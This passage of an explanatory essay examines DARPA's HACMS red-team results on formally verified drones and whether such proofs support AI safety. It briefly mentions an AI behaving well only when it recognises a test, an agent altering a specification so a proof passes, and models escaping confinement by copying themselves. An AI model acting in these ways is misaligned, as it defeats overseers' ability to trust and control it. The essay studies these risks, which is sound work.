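The Red Team also tried to prove some of Galois's code correct with its own tools. Draper's program CspGen turned C code into a description of the events it could produce, such as a light switching on. Oxford's checker, FDR, then searched for any sequence of events that the specification did not allow. Draper reports a full proof for only one program, which had two threads that each made a light blink. Even for this program, Draper's engineers had to model the hardware pins and part of the operating system by hand. Their specification gave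 the order in which each light should switch on and off but no timings, so a light blinking at the wrong speed would have passed.

SMACCMPilot was far larger, with 30 tasks. If each task had only ten possible states, there could be up to 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. The largest check Draper describes covered 1.2 trillion states, or about 10<sup>12</sup>, and took 64 machines five hours. There are ways to reduce the number of combinations, but Draper reports no proof for the whole autopilot. Draper also checked Tower's general rules for running tasks together and confirmed that they prevented deadlocks, in which tasks wait for each other forever. That result held for the numbers of threads and variables in some example programs, and Draper left a proof for all Tower programs to future work.

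### Whether the accounts conflict

Most of the favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible. The verified components kept the memory safety and isolation that the developers had set out to prove, but the vehicles as a whole still had serious weaknesses in areas that the proofs didn't cover. Klein and colleagues, who helped build the system, acknowledge that the tools "do not yet provide an overall proof of system security".

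The claim "hack-proof" conflicts with Draper's findings because it covers every attack. DARPA's statement that nobody has hacked "the system" is harder to judge. In context it refers to the rebuilt helicopter, and it could be true if "hacked" means an outsider took control in flight. Draper does not say in its public report whether the testers could have used the remaining communications flaws to do that. But Draper calls those flaws critical, so the lack of a known takeover is poor evidence that one is impossible.

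Cofer and colleagues write that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt portions of either aircraft, which seems to go further than Draper's report allows. Both aircraft received new geofencing software in Phase 3, and Draper reports a geofence violation on one of them. The Air Team may not have counted a faulty specification as an exploitable vulnerability, and the communications flaws may have been mainly on the ground vehicles. Cofer and colleagues also quote the Red Team's conclusion selectively. They end with the finding of no memory, arithmetic or isolation failures and leave out the next paragraph in Draper's report, which discusses the remaining problems.

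The Red Team wrote separate Vehicle Security Assessment Reports after each phase and at the end of the program, but none of them appears to be public. Without them, outsiders can't tell which aircraft crossed its geofence, which vehicles had the critical communications flaws, or what the testers managed to do with those flaws.

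## Whether the results support formal methods for AI safety

### Official praise and slow adoption

HACMS has probably changed official arguments about software more than it has changed drones. In 2025 DARPA argued for using formal methods across the US armed forces, with the program as its main example. It wrote that its tools could prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in "nearly all existing and future DoD systems". The agency says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It has also funded follow-on programs on older code, software certification and standard development tools.

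Another DARPA program, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), is meant to make the methods usable by ordinary engineers. Its researchers are building tools that guide non-experts towards designs easier to verify, and that reduce the work of repairing a proof after the code changes. DARPA admits that existing formal tools are less polished than ordinary ones, cost more at the start and take a long time to learn, but it says the long-term benefits make up for this.

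The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* recounts that Army Secretary Christine Wormuth, while looking at an autonomous test helicopter, asked how to stop someone from hacking it and using it against its owners. DARPA's director told her about HACMS. The article says the program "proved unequivocally" that the Little Bird and the quadcopter could be protected. That claim is too strong, because Draper reported critical communications flaws in the program's final vehicles. The Army later used formal methods to secure a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, in another DARPA test.

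DARPA's claim about existing systems also needs qualifying. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), an expert committee's report on military software, calls formal methods the "gold standard" but warns that they are hard to apply to code that was not designed with proofs in mind. Fisher had said much the same when she gave up on verifying legacy code. HACMS did show that old software can run unchanged inside a partition, which limits the damage the software can do but proves nothing about the code itself.

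Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) write in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that SMACCMPilot has not seen widespread adoption despite its formal guarantees. They describe two other open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, as the widely used ones. seL4 has been more widely adopted than SMACCMPilot, and the National Academies list Boeing, Collins Aerospace and DornerWorks among the companies that have used it. One likely reason is that a company can run a kernel underneath its existing software, while drone makers would have had to replace their autopilot and learn two new languages to use SMACCMPilot. Amorim and colleagues themselves ran ArduPilot and PX4 on top of seL4.

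The US military is also still working on adoption. In May 2026, nine years after HACMS ended, Forrest Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, gave a talk called *Provable Security* in which he discussed how to develop a strategy to bridge the "transition gap".

### Who cites HACMS in AI safety

Most people who cite HACMS by name write about defence or computer security. Explicit citations appear to be rare in AI safety, even among researchers who want mathematical guarantees for AI.

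Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, make the boldest version of that proposal. They argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The paper proposes that the machines at every stage, including the drones, should work only when given a proof of safety. This would require proving much more than HACMS proved about its own drone, and the paper doesn't cite the program in support of the scenario.

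*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. These approaches resemble in form what the Air Team did with AGREE, but on a far larger scale, and their definition doesn't depend on HACMS.

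The clearest link is Fisher, who founded HACMS and became chief executive of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in February 2026. ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up to pursue guarantees of this kind. He started it before Fisher arrived, so her appointment isn't evidence that HACMS inspired it.

### The case for carrying the results over

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is inadequate when someone is trying to break a system, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They also worry that an AI system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof doesn't have these weaknesses because it covers every input that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of.

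HACMS is one of the few cases in which determined, well-informed opponents tested that advantage on real vehicles. The Red Team remained confined to its partition, as seL4's proofs implied it would.

The other attraction for AI safety is that the Air Team never had to verify Linux, which was far too large for anyone to prove correct. Instead, a kernel of about 10,000 lines confined it. Modern AI models are also too large and too poorly understood for anyone to prove much about them, so a supporter of formal methods can reasonably suggest treating them the same way, by assuming the worst about the model and proving properties of the system that confines it.

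Sceptics can accept all of this. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is "broadly a fan" of using AI to develop verified software but says this is no substitute for working on AI safety. The speaker also says that building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, presumably meaning that developers who did so would lose out to those who didn't.

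Critics also argue that a proof that a drone will not crash would be very valuable even without advanced AI, so if such proofs were close to practical, somebody would probably be selling them. Nobody is, and the Air Team never claimed to have one. Supporters reply that the past is a poor guide because AI will bring stronger attackers, which will make proofs more valuable, and more capable mathematical tools, which will make them cheaper to produce. The point about cost is reasonable, but the reply does less to show that anyone could state what the proof should say.

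### Can anyone write down the property?

The rule "reject malformed messages" is easy to specify because the drone can apply it by checking only the message's length, format and authentication code. The result doesn't depend on the weather or the operator's intentions.

Amorim and colleagues study "stealthy attacks", in which an attacker sends commands that are harmful but correctly formed and authenticated, so checking form and authentication doesn't stop them. For example, one ArduPilot command opens the drone's parachute. According to the documentation, the motors must be armed, and the drone must be above a minimum altitude, not climbing, and not in either of two acrobatic flight modes. Earlier researchers found that the software didn't enforce these conditions, so an attacker could open the parachute during a climb.

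A second example involves PX4, which lets an operator change 200 settings by radio. One of them limits the pitch rate, the speed at which the drone tips its nose up or down. The default limit is 220 degrees per second, and PX4 accepts anything up to 1,800. But with two related settings turned up high, a pitch rate of only 221 caused a crash. A safe rule would make the highest accepted limit depend on those two settings, and somebody would have to work out that relationship from the way the aircraft flies.

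Amorim and colleagues argue that SMACCMPilot would be open to the same kind of attack wherever its protocol allowed a harmful but well-formed command. The Air Team had accepted this risk deliberately because it assumed that an authorised operator may order anything, even a crash. Amorim and colleagues instead built a monitor that sits in front of the autopilot and checks each command against extra rules, such as the parachute conditions. seL4 prevents compromised network software from bypassing the monitor.

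This counts in the supporters' favour because it shows that a specification can grow. Engineers can often write and reliably enforce a rule against a known danger, but somebody has to discover the danger first. The rules for a parachute are also much simpler than a rule against harm in general. If a person asks an AI model how a certain toxin works, whether the answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do months later, and none of that is in the message.

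The National Academies committee gives a simpler example. If the specification requires a service to take a line of input, parse it and execute it, engineers could prove that the service does so for every input. An attacker could then run any command, and the proof would still be correct, because it shows only that the service meets its specification, not that the service should behave that way.

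Dalrymple and colleagues would put the missing facts into the world model, but that model can be wrong. The ground vehicle in HACMS crashed into obstacles because its designers had modelled the brakes poorly, and brakes are much easier to model than people. Giving the model a range of values instead of a single value is a partial remedy. In the earlier invented example, the designers assumed a deceleration of 5 metres per second every second, and the real figure was 2.5. If they had assumed only that it lay between 2 and 5, they would have had to plan for the worst case, which is 2. The stopping distance from 10 metres per second is then 10² / (2 × 2), or 25 metres. A vehicle that began braking 25 metres from the obstacle would have stopped in 20 and missed it.

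The remedy makes the vehicle brake at two and a half times the original distance, and if the designers widen the range further to be safe, the vehicle will eventually be too cautious to use. They also have to know which quantities are uncertain. This is manageable for brakes, but Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA would require a model of what a new virus does inside a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares demands of this kind to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

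Supporters have a stronger case when they choose narrower properties. "This program can send data only through this channel" and "this program can't change the software that monitors it" are both statements about a computer, and they resemble properties that seL4's developers proved. Proving them would be useful for an advanced AI system. HACMS is good evidence that engineers can state and enforce such limits, but weak evidence that anyone could do the same for "do no harm".

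### The model and the software around it

HACMS did not verify any neural networks. This matters because proofs about ordinary code rely on the code's structure. In the ten-slot array example, one line compared the counter with the message length and another wrote a byte, so the prover could follow the counter from line to line. A neural network is mostly a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs look right. No single number stands for "the slot being written to". Many tasks also have no definition to prove the network against; for example, nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

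*Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes a way around this. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, then used an automated tool to extract the procedure it had learned as a Python program. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that the program adds correctly for all numbers, including those not in the network's training data.

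The speaker calls this a toy example, then argues that the law should ban AGI without quantitative safety bounds, much as it bans drugs without them. The example gives little support for such a law. The proof is about the Python program, so users would have to run that program in place of the network or show that the two always agree. Addition also has a complete definition that fits on one line. For a model that gives medical advice or writes software, researchers would need both a readable program that captures what the model does and a statement of what it ought to do.

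The remaining option is to verify the conventional software around the model, and HACMS is directly relevant to that. A company could use seL4 today to confine an AI model roughly as the Air Team confined its camera software. But the camera software was convenient to confine because the quadcopter could fly without it.

People usually use an AI model because they want to act on its output. If the helicopter were using its camera to circle a point on the ground, and a neural network located the point in each image, the designers would have to open a channel for the flight computer to receive the network's output. If the network chose the wrong point, seL4 would pass it on unchanged. A monitor like the one that Amorim and colleagues built could reject some wrong outputs, such as points outside the permitted area, but it could not determine which of two permitted points was correct.

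The same limit applies to an AI model that only writes text. Verified isolation might stop it from copying itself to another machine or reading files that it shouldn't, although seL4's proofs don't cover leaks through timing. Isolation wouldn't stop the model from persuading a person to do something foolish. HACMS is therefore encouraging for someone mainly worried about AI models breaking out of the computers that run them, but much less so for someone worried about bad advice.

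The National Academies committee was also careful to limit its praise for formal methods. It wrote that AI and systems that combine software with physical machinery, as drones do, each deserve a separate study.

### What proofs cost, and what AI changes

seL4 shows why cost was such a serious objection. Proving its roughly 10,000 lines of code correct took eleven person-years. At the same rate, proving the 48,000 lines of SMACCMPilot's generated code would have taken more than 50 person-years, and the 87,000 lines on the helicopter's mission computer nearly 100. These are rough figures, and the real cost might grow faster than the number of lines. The proof also kept growing. According to the National Academies, it went from 200,000 lines at the kernel's first release to well over a million now, and people wrote most of them by hand.

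Weaker properties take less work to verify. The Air Team got memory safety for most of the autopilot from the rules of the Ivory language, without a proof for each program. Britain's iFACTS system, which helps air traffic controllers predict conflicts between aircraft, has 250,000 lines of code. According to the National Academies, its proofs cover both correct behaviour and the absence of certain run-time failures. Its prover verified more than 150,000 separate conditions automatically in about three hours, partly because the programming language left out features that make proofs difficult.

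Amazon has since shown that verified software can be practical at a very large scale. In early 2024 it deployed a formally verified replacement for the program that decides who may use which resources on its cloud service. The new program runs more than a billion times a second and answers requests three times as fast as the old one. The committee observes, though, that all of its success stories relied on experts, most of whom had or were earning a PhD in a related field. Few organisations could have hired such people for every program they wanted to verify.

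AI is weakening this objection. The committee reports that more efficient solvers and AI-based methods have greatly expanded proof automation, and it suggests investing in AI models that help programmers construct proofs.

Software also keeps changing after the first proof. The National Academies describe automated proofs that fail after an edit as trivial as renaming a variable. But AI agents could take over the work of repairing proofs, so there is little reason to assume that verified software will always take as much labour as seL4 did.

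Users also don't need to trust the AI agents that write a proof. A small program checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so even a dishonest or careless agent can't get a false proof past a sound checker. This is an advantage over asking an AI model whether code is safe, which requires users to trust its answer.

However, the checker doesn't verify that the specification captures what the user wants. Suppose somebody asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. The agent could write a program that always returns an empty list, and the checker would accept it because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The user forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Anyone who ran the sorting program would notice the omission immediately, but a similar omission in a geofence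 specification may be harder to spot. One of the HACMS aircraft crossed its geofence even though HACMS had paid experts to prevent such mistakes.

The National Academies committee suggests also using AI to write specifications, either by translating ordinary prose into formal statements or by inferring them from test cases. This would save time, but someone would still have to judge whether the formal version matched what people wanted. An AI agent under pressure to finish might also change the requirement to make the proof succeed, as some engineers using AGREE had done.

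Faster proofs should still improve specifications somewhat. If a proof attempt takes an afternoon instead of a year, engineers can try a draft specification, see what it fails to rule out and write a better one. They can also prove many more of the properties they think of. But extra proofs about memory or message format, however many, would not have exposed the replay flaw in SMACCMPilot. Draper's analysts had to notice the flaw before they had a property to check.
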